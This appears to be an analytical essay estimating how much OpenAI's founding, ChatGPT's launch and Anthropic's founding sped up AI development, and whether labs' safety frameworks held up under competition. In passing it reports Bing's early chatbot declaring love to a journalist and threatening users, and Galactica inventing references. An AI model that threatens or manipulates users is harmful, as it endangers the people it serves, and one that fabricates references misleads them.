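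A delay of one to three years therefore seems more likely for a public chatbot as good as ChatGPT. Three years is plausible if Google had stayed cautious and no start-up had pressured it to release one. A seven-year delay would mean that nobody released such a chatbot until late 2029, even though several rich companies already had most of what they needed to build it. If OpenAI had never been founded in 2015, the delay would have been somewhat longer, because GPT-2 would not have existed either, but there is too little evidence to estimate how much longer.

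### Time to prepare

Another participant in the same discussion accepted that OpenAI had brought language models forward but doubted that safety researchers had lost any useful time as a result. Before language models, many researchers assumed that an advanced AI would resemble an ordinary computer program more than a human mind, and would pursue its goals with no sense of what people meant. Language models cast doubt on both assumptions. If most of the earlier research was a dead end, a few more years of it would have achieved little. On this view, the useful time is the period between the first models on which researchers can make real progress and the arrival of AGI.

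Whether OpenAI lengthened or shortened that interval depends on how the two dates are related. The commenter who estimated three to seven years set out four possibilities.

| Relation between language models and AGI | What could make it true | Effect of OpenAI's early start on time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| AGI might have come without language models first | Researchers could reach AGI by another route, such as reinforcement learning | Possibly a large gain |
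| Language models always come a fixed time before AGI | Whenever they appear, they attract the money and people that AGI needs | None |
| Language models come first, and OpenAI widened the gap | AGI has to wait for cheaper computing | Longer |
| Language models come first, and OpenAI narrowed the gap | An early boom speeds up the later steps even more | Shorter |

The commenter thought the second was closest to the truth, because language models are impressive and practical enough to drive AGI development. The overhang argument supports an answer between the second and the third, since developers who started late could have made up part of the delay.

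The argument also depends on how valuable safety research was before language models existed. Suppose OpenAI brought language models forward by x years and AGI by y years, and that a year of safety research without language models is worth a fraction v of a year with them. Useful research time then changes by x(1 − v) − y years. If both dates moved by two years and the earlier research was worthless, the change is zero. If the earlier research was half as valuable as research with language models, useful research time falls by one year. If it was half as valuable and language models moved by two years but AGI by only one, the change is again zero.

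The earlier research had some value. RLHF, for example, came out of work on games and simulated robots, before any language model was good enough to benefit from it. So v is above zero, and bringing both dates forward equally did lose some useful time, though less than the calendar time.

Safety researchers also didn't need ChatGPT to get these benefits. Another participant in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* pointed out that they were already doing good work on OpenAI's publicly available GPT-3 models before ChatGPT came out. The argument about preparation therefore supports somebody training such models early much more than it supports OpenAI drawing the whole industry's attention to them.

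## What difference did the timing of ChatGPT's release make?

ChatGPT drew the whole industry's attention to language models about three and a half months before GPT-4 would probably have done so. That head start seems to have brought AGI forward by weeks rather than months. It had more effect on which company owned the first popular chatbot, and perhaps on how soon governments took AI seriously.

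### Why OpenAI released it in November

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article in which Brockman recalled that nobody at the company was "that enamored by it". In autumn 2022, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot to concentrate on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after their staff had shown little interest in those tools and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off widespread excitement about AI.

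By Mallaby's account, OpenAI also rushed to release ChatGPT because it heard that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos* gives the same account, and describes a hasty decision to put a new chat interface on an existing model, GPT-3.5. Anthropic did have a chatbot, but was not about to release it. One participant in a later online discussion thought there was about a 30% chance that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of it.

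Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much from the release. Altman announced it as "an early demo". Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the release, according to an account quoted in Willison (2023). Others bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but one million signed up in five days.

OpenAI therefore can't have picked the date to start a race. The low expectations also suggest that OpenAI could easily have dropped the release. If Altman had learned in mid-November that the rumour was false, he might well have decided not to release the chatbot.

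### What the other companies had

Google could have released a chatbot about two years before ChatGPT came out. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had built the program that became LaMDA and urged the company to let the public use it. Managers stalled, and both men left in 2021, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. They founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022. The chatbots attracted users who wanted to talk to invented characters, but Google wasn't alarmed.

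Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave his reasons for waiting in an April 2026 interview reported by the marketing news site PPC Land. He said the internal version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" than the limited one Google let people try in 2022, and that years of measuring search results had given Google a higher standard for new products. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* adds a commercial motive. People who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click around the web, and Google makes its money from their clicks.

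Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Dario Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly because he didn't want to trigger a race, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said two years later, "but it's not totally clear-cut." The company launched Claude in March 2023.

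Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stayed silent. OpenAI's behaviour doesn't quite fit, because a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would have released its chatbot as soon as it worked, without waiting for a rumour. OpenAI held back because its managers saw little value in the product, and they seem to have changed their minds when they heard that a rival apparently saw more.

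On 15 November, Meta put Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on a public website. Meta took it down three days later, after scientists showed that it wrote confident nonsense and invented references. So soon after that, Meta would have been unlikely to try another chatbot that winter. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI had not presented it as a scientific authority.

OpenAI itself already had a better model, GPT-4, which it had finished training in August 2022 and was testing. Jordi Ribas, who led the work on Microsoft's search engine Bing, later wrote that OpenAI had also shown the model to Microsoft that summer. Several companies therefore had the technology for a popular chatbot by November, but few were willing to release one under their own names.

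### How the industry responded

Google's caution lasted only a few weeks after the launch. In December, employees asked their executives whether the company was missing an opportunity, and the executives answered that releasing such models too quickly could damage Google's reputation (Gizmodo, *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*). But *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that the company soon gave one of its AI teams a memo that made a response to ChatGPT a priority. Google announced a test version of Bard on 6 February, days after Pichai had promised investors something "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

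Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot the next day. Bard then made a mistake about a space telescope in one of its first advertisements, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. The executives had been right about the risk to Google's reputation, but they had come to think that waiting was riskier.

It isn't clear whether ChatGPT or Microsoft did more to end Google's hesitation. In its antitrust case against Google, the US Justice Department argued that the hesitation ended once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public, according to Fortune (2023). This argument suited the department, which wanted to show that Google improves its products when it faces competition in search. The dates suggest ChatGPT mattered more, since newspapers reported a "code red" at Google in December, a month before Microsoft announced its $10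 billion investment. But if the department is even partly right, a launch by Microsoft alone would have had much the same effect.

### If OpenAI had waited

The counterfactual that changes history least is one in which OpenAI sticks to its decision to shelve the chatbot. Every model that existed in November 2022 still exists, but the public can't talk to GPT-3.5 that month. This is a good counterfactual because it had been the company's actual plan a few weeks earlier.

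The launches that followed ChatGPT give a rough idea of who would have come next.

| Chatbot | Launch | Weeks after ChatGPT | Did the date depend on ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing, using GPT-4 | 7 February 2023 | 10 | Somewhat, though Microsoft already had the model |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 15 | Probably little |
| Anthropic's Claude | 14 March 2023 | 15 | Probably a lot |
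| Google's Bard, open to the public | 21 March 2023 | 16 | Probably a lot |

Without ChatGPT, OpenAI or Microsoft would most likely have released a similar chatbot soon afterwards. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, with chatbots that would let people try it. Microsoft wanted to use GPT-4 to compete with Google whether or not ChatGPT existed. Either launch would have given the public a better model than GPT-3.5 by about March, although Microsoft might have taken longer to launch its Bing chatbot without the encouragement of ChatGPT's success.

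One participant in the discussion of Critch's essay guessed that Google and similar companies were only about six months from releases of their own. NDTV reports that Pichai said in October 2025 that, without OpenAI's launch, Google would probably have released its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He admitted that the chatbot still had a lot of problems.

The six-month estimate seems too short if no other company had launched anything. Google had turned down its own researchers since about 2020, and its executives were still defending that policy two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Pichai also has a reason to say that Google was close. The estimate is more plausible if Microsoft or OpenAI had launched first, but Google would then still have been responding to a rival, at a later date.

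Bard was also a poor substitute for ChatGPT. In the same discussion, some weeks after Bard opened to the public, the commenter who estimated OpenAI's whole effect at three to seven years gave Google only a 50% chance of producing a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024. A weak chatbot from Google might have drawn much less public attention than ChatGPT did.

A start-up could also have released a chatbot like ChatGPT. Suleyman, who had worked on LaMDA at Google and calls it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", left to found Inflection AI with Hoffman in 2022. They raised about $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 advanced chips, but by the time they released their chatbot, he told ITPro, "all bets were off". Inflection would have had a better chance if ChatGPT had not come first, but GPT-4 would probably still have beaten it.

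The best estimate is therefore that a chatbot that could cause the same excitement would have arrived about 15 weeks later. The delay could have been six months or more if OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to software developers, as it had with GPT-3, and Microsoft had been slow to release its Bing chatbot.

### One to four weeks or eight to sixteen

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Habryka debated how much such a delay would have mattered for AGI. Habryka claimed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano called this unreasonable. He thought much of OpenAI's value came from GPT-4 and OpenAI's other products, and that people would soon have noticed what the models could do even without ChatGPT. He preferred to ask how much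 investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

Habryka defended the number by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total varies by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on which products succeed. ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product of recent years, so he thought it could easily account for $10 billion of that, or 8–20%.

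Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Once he saw Habryka's total, he accepted the $10 billion, an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if the extra investment lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that skipping the release would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

A simple formula shows where one or two weeks might come from. If investment grows by a fraction g each year, a lasting increase of x moves the investment curve forward by ln(1 + x)/ln(1 + g) years. If investment doubles every year (g = 1), a 2% increase moves the curve forward by 1.5 weeks and a 5% increase by 3.7 weeks. Christiano's figures are a little lower, which makes sense if extra money brings diminishing returns and research also depends on a limited number of skilled people. If investment grows by only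 50% a year, the same increases move the curve forward by 2.5 and 6.3 weeks.

Another participant in the discussion thought Habryka's total was too high. They argued that $50 billion would let each of four large companies hire and equip about 55,000 people, a quarter to half of its existing workforce, and that no company could expand that much in a year. They suggested about $50 billion for all the major companies together. A smaller total makes ChatGPT more important if the $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT itself is unchanged. With $100 billion for new companies and $50 billion for the large ones, ChatGPT increased investment by nearly 7%, equal to almost five weeks of growth if investment doubles every year.

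Habryka accepted most of Christiano's reasoning, but thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than ordinary AI investment does, and so would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to bring AGI closer as a dollar spent on AGI research. If a tenth of ordinary investment goes to AGI research and the rest to applications, while all the money ChatGPT attracted goes to AGI research, the ratio is about five.

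Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka's total was 8–16 weeks, so the other five or six must come from his second change. That was mainly an allowance for the small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. Soon afterwards he raised his estimate of the launch's impact by 50%, after UBS analysts reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. Willison thought 30 million was more reliable, because the larger figure came from a firm that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions.

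### How much of the delay would have lasted

The two estimates are easier to compare as shares of the original delay. If the public had discovered chatbots 15 weeks later and AGI had come four weeks later as a result, that share would be 27%.

| Delay to the first popular chatbot | Share still left at AGI, Christiano | Share still left at AGI, Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| 15 weeks, until GPT-4 | 7–27% | 53–107% |
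| 26 weeks, until a launch by Google | 4–15% | 31–62% |

Habryka's upper figure looks too high if GPT-4 would have been the next chatbot. AGI would be delayed by more than the chatbot was only if the delay grew over time, which could happen if, for example, the lost weeks also held back AI systems that would have helped with research. But the events that Habryka worried about, such as Google and Microsoft committing to a race, would still have happened, just 15 weeks later.

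Another participant in the online debate argued that the share was small. Between November 2022 and March 2023, the companies that mattered most already had plenty of money and were working close to full speed, so research would have continued during the wait for GPT-4. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and commercially useful when it came out. Christiano's overhang argument also suggests a small share.

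How much of the delay lasts depends largely on what limits investment. If companies need a set amount of time after a shock to raise money, hire people and order chips, delaying the shock by a week delays the investment by a week. If they invest according to what the best models can do and how much revenue they bring in, the date of the first chatbot hardly matters once GPT-4 is out. The same participant thought the truth was somewhere in between.

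### What investment has done since

Habryka's $10 billion now looks small. Alphabet's capital spending was about $30 billion in 2022 and hardly rose in 2023. In the April 2026 interview, Pichai confirmed that it would be $175–185 billion that year, mostly for AI infrastructure. If ChatGPT caused a tenth of that increase, its effect on Alphabet alone would be about $15 billion a year.

But when investment grows quickly, a short delay can change a year's spending by a large sum. Alphabet's spending has to grow about 78% a year to go from $32 billion in 2023 to $180 billion in 2026. If a later start had delayed all of that growth by 15 weeks, Alphabet would have spent about $153 billion in 2026, or $27 billion less. AGI would still have come at most 15 weeks later if its date depended only on that spending. So Habryka seems to have been right about the dollars, and may even have been too cautious,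 while Christiano was right that the better question is how much earlier the money was spent.

Habryka's multiplier has also been fairly accurate. He expected ChatGPT's money to go to general-purpose AI rather than narrow applications, and much of the growth since then has paid for data centres that train and run large general models. Some of that equipment also serves older products, though. Pichai said Google's self-driving car company, Waymo, competes with model training for the same chips.

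The timing of the boom doesn't show whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 prompted it, because customers had seen both models by the time Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips took off. Those sales more than doubled between the quarter ending in April 2023 and the quarter ending in July. Pichai attributes the later growth to customer demand, and says that Google could sell more computing power than it has. His account fits the view that companies respond more to useful products than to when the first shock came.

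But he also says that the supply of memory and silicon wafers can't expand quickly, no matter how much companies spend, so any head start in building chip factories would probably have lasted. If between a fifth and a half of a 15-week delay lasted, AGI would have come three to eight weeks later. That is a guess too, but it falls between the two men's estimates for reasons that each of them accepted.

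### Products, owners and release habits

The launch may have changed the direction of AI more than its pace. Before November 2022, OpenAI was working on specialised tools and Google was using language models mainly to improve its search results. If Microsoft had launched first, many people would have first encountered the technology as a feature of Bing, and OpenAI might not have owned the most popular chatbot. People would probably still have come to use general chatbots, because a program that can answer almost any question is an obvious product once somebody has shown that it works.

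Being first gave OpenAI a lasting advantage with consumers. Willison notes that ChatGPT went from an unnoticed demo to 800 million users in three years, and it grew further in 2026. According to NDTV, Amodei has said that Anthropic lost its lead in that market by holding Claude back. A delay of 15 weeks might not have changed OpenAI's advantage if it had still come first with GPT-4. The delay would have mattered more if Microsoft had kept public attention on Bing, or if Anthropic had changed its mind and launched Claude that winter. Even so, Anthropic later overtook OpenAI in revenue by selling largely to businesses.

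ChatGPT's success was a major reason Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. Pichai said the company had to change its structure as well as its products in the months after the launch, according to PPC Land. The two labs had often worked on similar problems and needed the same chips, so Google might have merged them eventually anyway. A strong launch by Microsoft would probably have forced the merger within months. The merger changed who led Google's research and ended an internal rivalry, so even a short delay could have affected which projects its researchers chose that year.

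The end of cautious releases is harder to attribute to timing. Mallaby argues that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Google's change of policy supports him. Weeks after the launch, TheWrap had predicted that ChatGPT would make it easier for Google to release a chatbot, because OpenAI would take the early criticism and teach people to expect mistakes. Once one company had taken that criticism and set those expectations, the others no longer faced the same risk.

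But those habits were already weakening. Stability AI had let anyone download Stable Diffusion in August 2022, Character.AI had opened to the public in September, and Meta had tried Galactica in November. GPT-4 and Bing would have exposed Google to the same pressure the following spring. So even without ChatGPT, it seems that caution like Google's would have lasted only a few more months, unless Microsoft had also decided to wait. Microsoft was the company least likely to wait, because it had little to lose in search and a lot to gain.

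### Public attention and regulation

ChatGPT brought AI risk to the attention of governments, which Perrigo presents as a counterpoint to Amodei's decision to hold Claude back. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman testified to the US Senate in May and Amodei in July, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. Almost all of this also came after GPT-4, so without ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, a similar series of events would probably have happened a few months later.

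Skipping the launch of ChatGPT might have delayed regulation more than research, because officials respond mainly to public attention, while researchers continue without it. If, for example, it had delayed the political response by 15 weeks and AGI by four, governments would have had 11 fewer weeks to prepare. For anyone who expects regulation to help, this possibility is an argument for the early launch, though not a strong one, since governments have taken years to act on most of the warnings they have received.

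Habryka worried that the launch would make regulation harder because it committed Google and Microsoft to racing, and he considered both less careful than the labs leading at the time. Another commenter replied that large companies often support rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, as when taxi companies lobbied against ride-sharing start-ups. Both effects would also have followed a launch in March, so neither is much evidence that the choice of month mattered.

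### Would slower launches have caused less alarm?

The participant who thought Google was six months away also worried that slower releases would have had less impact on the public. ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 appeared within four months, and people were startled by how fast AI was moving. If the same products had come out over two years, each would have looked like a small improvement on the last, and people might have gradually got used to them.

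The history of GPT-3 gives this idea some support. Developers could use the model from 2020, and OpenAI improved it several times before November 2022, but the public hardly noticed. The rapid launches also persuaded some people who had opposed early release. One person concerned about AI risk wrote after ChatGPT's release that OpenAI's policy of releasing models early, to give the world longer to take them seriously, now seemed "less crazy". The writer thought rivals would have rushed to catch up whenever such a product appeared, and that a later rush might be more dangerous because more cheap computing power would be available.

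The opposite argument is that the good effects of the launch might have happened without it. Someone would eventually have released a model that frightened the public. If competition had also been slower until then, the fright might have come at the same stage of AI development, with just as much time left to prepare. In that case, the launch should be blamed for speeding up the race and not credited with raising the alarm.

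The argument about gradual launches also concerns a different counterfactual from the one in which OpenAI shelves its chatbot. Skipping ChatGPT would have removed the first and weakest of the launches rather than spreading them out, and most people would have gone straight from knowing almost nothing about language models to using GPT-4. They might also have first used it through Bing, which in February 2023 declared its love to one journalist and threatened some other users. That would probably have caused more alarm than ChatGPT did, though later.

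Truly gradual launches would have required several companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, to hold back for longer. The public might then have been calmer, but competition would also have been weaker. Both sides of this debate agree that the public needed some kind of demonstration, but they disagree about whether an early, popular product was worth the investment it attracted. The answer depends on how much use governments and safety researchers made of the extra weeks.

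## Did founding Anthropic speed up the race or make it safer?

Founding Anthropic probably brought powerful AI forward by weeks or a few months, because it added a well-funded competitor to a small field. It probably also led other companies to write safety rules sooner. It is harder to tell whether those rules have made AI safer, since several companies, including Anthropic, have loosened theirs as competition has grown.

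Former employees told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a role.

### The founding argument

Anthropic has called its strategy "a calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes the passage.

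Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company builds large models instead of only studying other people's. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems with near-human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. The company admitted that building them created a difficult trade-off, because it had to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies".

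The remaining premise is that Anthropic's example will improve other companies' behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The idea is that if one company shows it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, others will have to compete with it on safety. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach calls this premise the "load-bearing claim".

All three premises are counterfactual. Powerful AI is "coming regardless" only if it would arrive at about the same time without Anthropic. Having a careful developer at the frontier helps only if it is better than whoever would otherwise be there, and its example raises standards only if rivals would have done less without it. The 2023 essay did little to defend the third premise. Matuschak objected in *Anthropic* that the essay never discussed why other labs would pay attention to the company's safety work,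 or how its founders, funders and employees would resist the enormous incentives to accelerate.

A careful new lab's effect on safety depends heavily on its rivals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 19% (1 − 0.9²). Adding a careful lab with a 2% chance raises the total to 20.6%. If another 10% lab would otherwise have taken its place, the total would have been 27.1%, so the careful lab lowers the risk. If no lab would have taken its place, it lowers the risk only if it persuades the other two to cut their own risks to below about 9.1% each. It could also increase their risks by hurrying them.

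### What else the founders could have done

The founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after it had published GPT-3, so a counterfactual that changes as little as possible has to keep GPT-3. Perhaps the smallest change is that they fail to raise the $124 million that Dubach reports for their first big funding round, in May 2021, and have to do something else.

| What the founders do instead | Effect of founding Anthropic on pace, by comparison | Effect on safety, by comparison |
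|---|---|---|
| Stay at OpenAI | Somewhat faster, through extra money and rivalry | An independent example, but less influence inside OpenAI |
| Join Google | Research slightly faster, releases probably more so | An independent example, but less help for a cautious company |
| Leave for academia | Clearly faster | Much more safety research on large models |
| Found a lab that does only safety research | Clearly faster | Better access to models, but a strong incentive to sell them |

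In the waiting-time model, suppose OpenAI and three other labs each produce advances at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the founders add another 0.2 wherever they build AI. The average wait for an advance is one year whether they work at OpenAI, Google or a new company. If they stop building frontier models, the wait rises to 1.25 years. The founders' skills therefore matter only in the last two rows of the table. In the first two, any acceleration must come from new investment and the pressure one more company puts on the others.

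That pressure may have started early, when a false rumour about Anthropic's chatbot helped to hurry OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been no rumour, and ChatGPT might not have launched that month. Anthropic may therefore have helped to set off the rush while it was deliberately holding Claude back. On the earlier estimate for the launch, that alone would have brought AGI forward by three to eight weeks.

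Staying would also have given the founders some say over what OpenAI released, though they had already decided that this wasn't enough. The split was not necessarily permanent, since OpenAI discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023. If they had gone to Google, where Amodei had worked, they would have had plenty of chips, and their managers would have been reluctant to release chatbots. They might have persuaded Google to scale up sooner, but even Jeff Dean, who headed Google Research, couldn't do that.

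Christiano chose something close to the last alternative. He left OpenAI in early 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR. METR tests companies' models but doesn't build its own. A larger group could have done more. With $124 million it could have trained a model like GPT-3, but it would have struggled to pay for the far more expensive ones that followed.

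Safety researchers had a stronger reason to build their own models in 2021 than they do now. Anyone who wanted to examine the internals of a model like GPT-3 had to wait nearly two years for Meta to release its copy. By December 2026, the best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best closed one. But outsiders still can't see how the leading companies train their models or make them adopt safer methods. Anthropic can see how its own models are trained and change the method, which is now the better argument for safety researchers having their own company.

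### The case that it accelerated AI

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Much of that money might otherwise have gone to OpenAI, Google or chip makers. If Anthropic's existence has raised total investment in frontier AI by 10–25%, and that investment doubles every year, the formula used for ChatGPT implies that investment is 7–17 weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be. The percentages are guesses, and the arrival of AGI would probably move forward by less than investment has.

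Critics also blame the founders for what they did before 2021. Anthropic says its founding team led the effort to train GPT-3, and four of the seven founders co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed other labs how predictably models improve as they get larger. One critic argues that scaling up GPT and then starting a competitor each sped up AI so much that nothing the founders did later could make up for it.

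The first half of that charge concerns OpenAI's history, because GPT-3 would exist even if nobody had founded Anthropic. But it weakens the premise that powerful AI was coming regardless, because the people who said so had done more than almost anyone to bring it closer. If they had refused to scale up GPT-2, a model comparable to GPT-3 might have arrived about a year later.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies follow money and regulation changes where the money is. He also points out that Amodei, who warns of a race to the bottom, runs the company that is "currently winning that AI race". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about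 safety (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's lead in late 2026 does not by itself show how much the company has sped up AI. Google matched the September score of Anthropic's best model within 52 days, so without that model the frontier would have been set back by less than two months. Anthropic probably has a larger effect through what its competitors do to keep up, but nobody has measured this.

Defenders reply that other companies would have built frontier AI without Anthropic. One participant in an online discussion, who was unsure whether the company had done more good than harm, argued that the fair comparison is with a world where only OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at the frontier. The participant questioned whether those two would have worked as closely with Britain's AI Security Institute or done as many safety tests, and whether people who care about safety would have hundreds of billions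 of dollars to spend on it. Anthropic's employees, many of whom came from the AI safety community, hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares.

This is the right comparison, but it supports Anthropic's case less than it seems to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed at the frontier when Anthropic arrived, so Anthropic mostly added a competitor. It also partly replaced others, because Amazon, which invested billions in Anthropic, would probably have backed another developer, and businesses would have bought AI from another company. The actual case lies between the empty place and the full replacement in the numerical example above.

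The defence also assumes that extra care makes a real difference. If advanced AI is very hard to control, a slightly more careful company may be almost as dangerous as the rest. Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they are willing to hold them back. He thinks that how people build AI matters enormously in a world with many developers.

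### The Claude 3 dispute

Some early supporters believed that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the frontier. Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, came away thinking that the company would build the best models it could for research but let the public use only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had the same impression. This was easy to believe because Anthropic wrote in a 2023 essay that it had finally released Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models was narrowing.

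In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise to stay behind the frontier. Some employees answered that this might have been a general aim a couple of years earlier, but had never been an explicit commitment. A more sceptical observer suggested that people in the safety community had heard what they wanted to hear. No written promise has been found, but several people with reason to listen closely thought Anthropic had made one, so Amodei probably said something that encouraged that belief.

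One defender thought the release of Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI launch its next model early, and estimated that the release could bring AGI forward by about three months at most. To launch three months early, the defender reasoned, OpenAI would have to save time on safety testing or product development, since it could hardly cut back on training a model that had to beat Claude. Cutting safety tests would be worrying mainly as a precedent for more dangerous models.

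Others noted that Claude 3 was only a little better than a year-old model, though one replied that the appearance of a lead can spur competitors as much as a real one. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks later but didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, so it doesn't appear to have rushed out its next generation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what its schedule would have been without Claude 3. The lasting change was that Anthropic itself has regularly released frontier models ever since.

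### Did other companies follow its safety rules?

The safety frameworks that the leading labs published in 2023 and 2024 are the clearest test of the "race to the top". Each lab promised to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and strengthen its safeguards when a model reached a threshold. The labs set the intervals between tests partly by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

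| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| First version | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 17 May 2024 |
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse, autonomy | Cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Autonomy, biosecurity, cyberattacks, AI research |
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
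| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or deployment | No release above "medium" risk, no further development at "critical" | Pause, or add other protections |

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. The frameworks also share details that the three companies are unlikely to have invented separately, such as repeating tests after a set multiple of effective compute. But the similarities might come from a common source. Anthropic credited ARC's evaluations team with originating the idea and with work that inspired Anthropic's own policy.

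Governments were also pressing all the companies at once. Before its November 2023 summit, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced in late October that it was writing one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised to do the same by February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI then published theirs in the first ten days of that month. Those four seem much more likely to have been meeting the deadline than imitating Anthropic.

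Anthropic's example probably mattered most to OpenAI, its closest rival, and to the governments. Officials could more easily ask companies for a promise to pause once one commercial developer had made it. Without Anthropic, ARC would still have had the idea and the summits would still have taken place, so similar frameworks would probably have appeared within a year or so, though they might have been less demanding.

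The frameworks have also weakened in a similar order. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system. If the spread of the frameworks is evidence of Anthropic's influence, the spread of these exceptions may be too, though common pressure could again explain both.

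Later comparisons of safety practices are mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment by testing its models more broadly and working with outside testers, which is the kind of overtaking we would expect in a race to the top. But xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned their bans on military uses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a general retreat.

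### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the company reasoned that a developer acting alone would fall behind the others while doing little to reduce the overall risk. CAIS warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

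Replication lags partly support Anthropic's reasoning, since Google catches up so quickly that a pause by Anthropic alone would delay the frontier by only weeks. But the promise to pause was also meant to influence other companies, and it could do that only if Anthropic kept it when doing so hurt the company. A company that gives up the promise because its rivals won't stop is also admitting that its example hasn't changed them enough.

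Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the original policy was never worth much. She says Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm current chatbots do. In her view, the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

Amodei had already lost some confidence in competition as a way of improving safety. In January 2026 he wrote that the intensity of the race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of losing control of AI. He concluded, "I believe the only solution is legislation", in a passage that Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. In June Anthropic asked for the industry to have an "option to slow or temporarily pause", the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports. By September Amodei was arguing that developers must improve their models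 more slowly.

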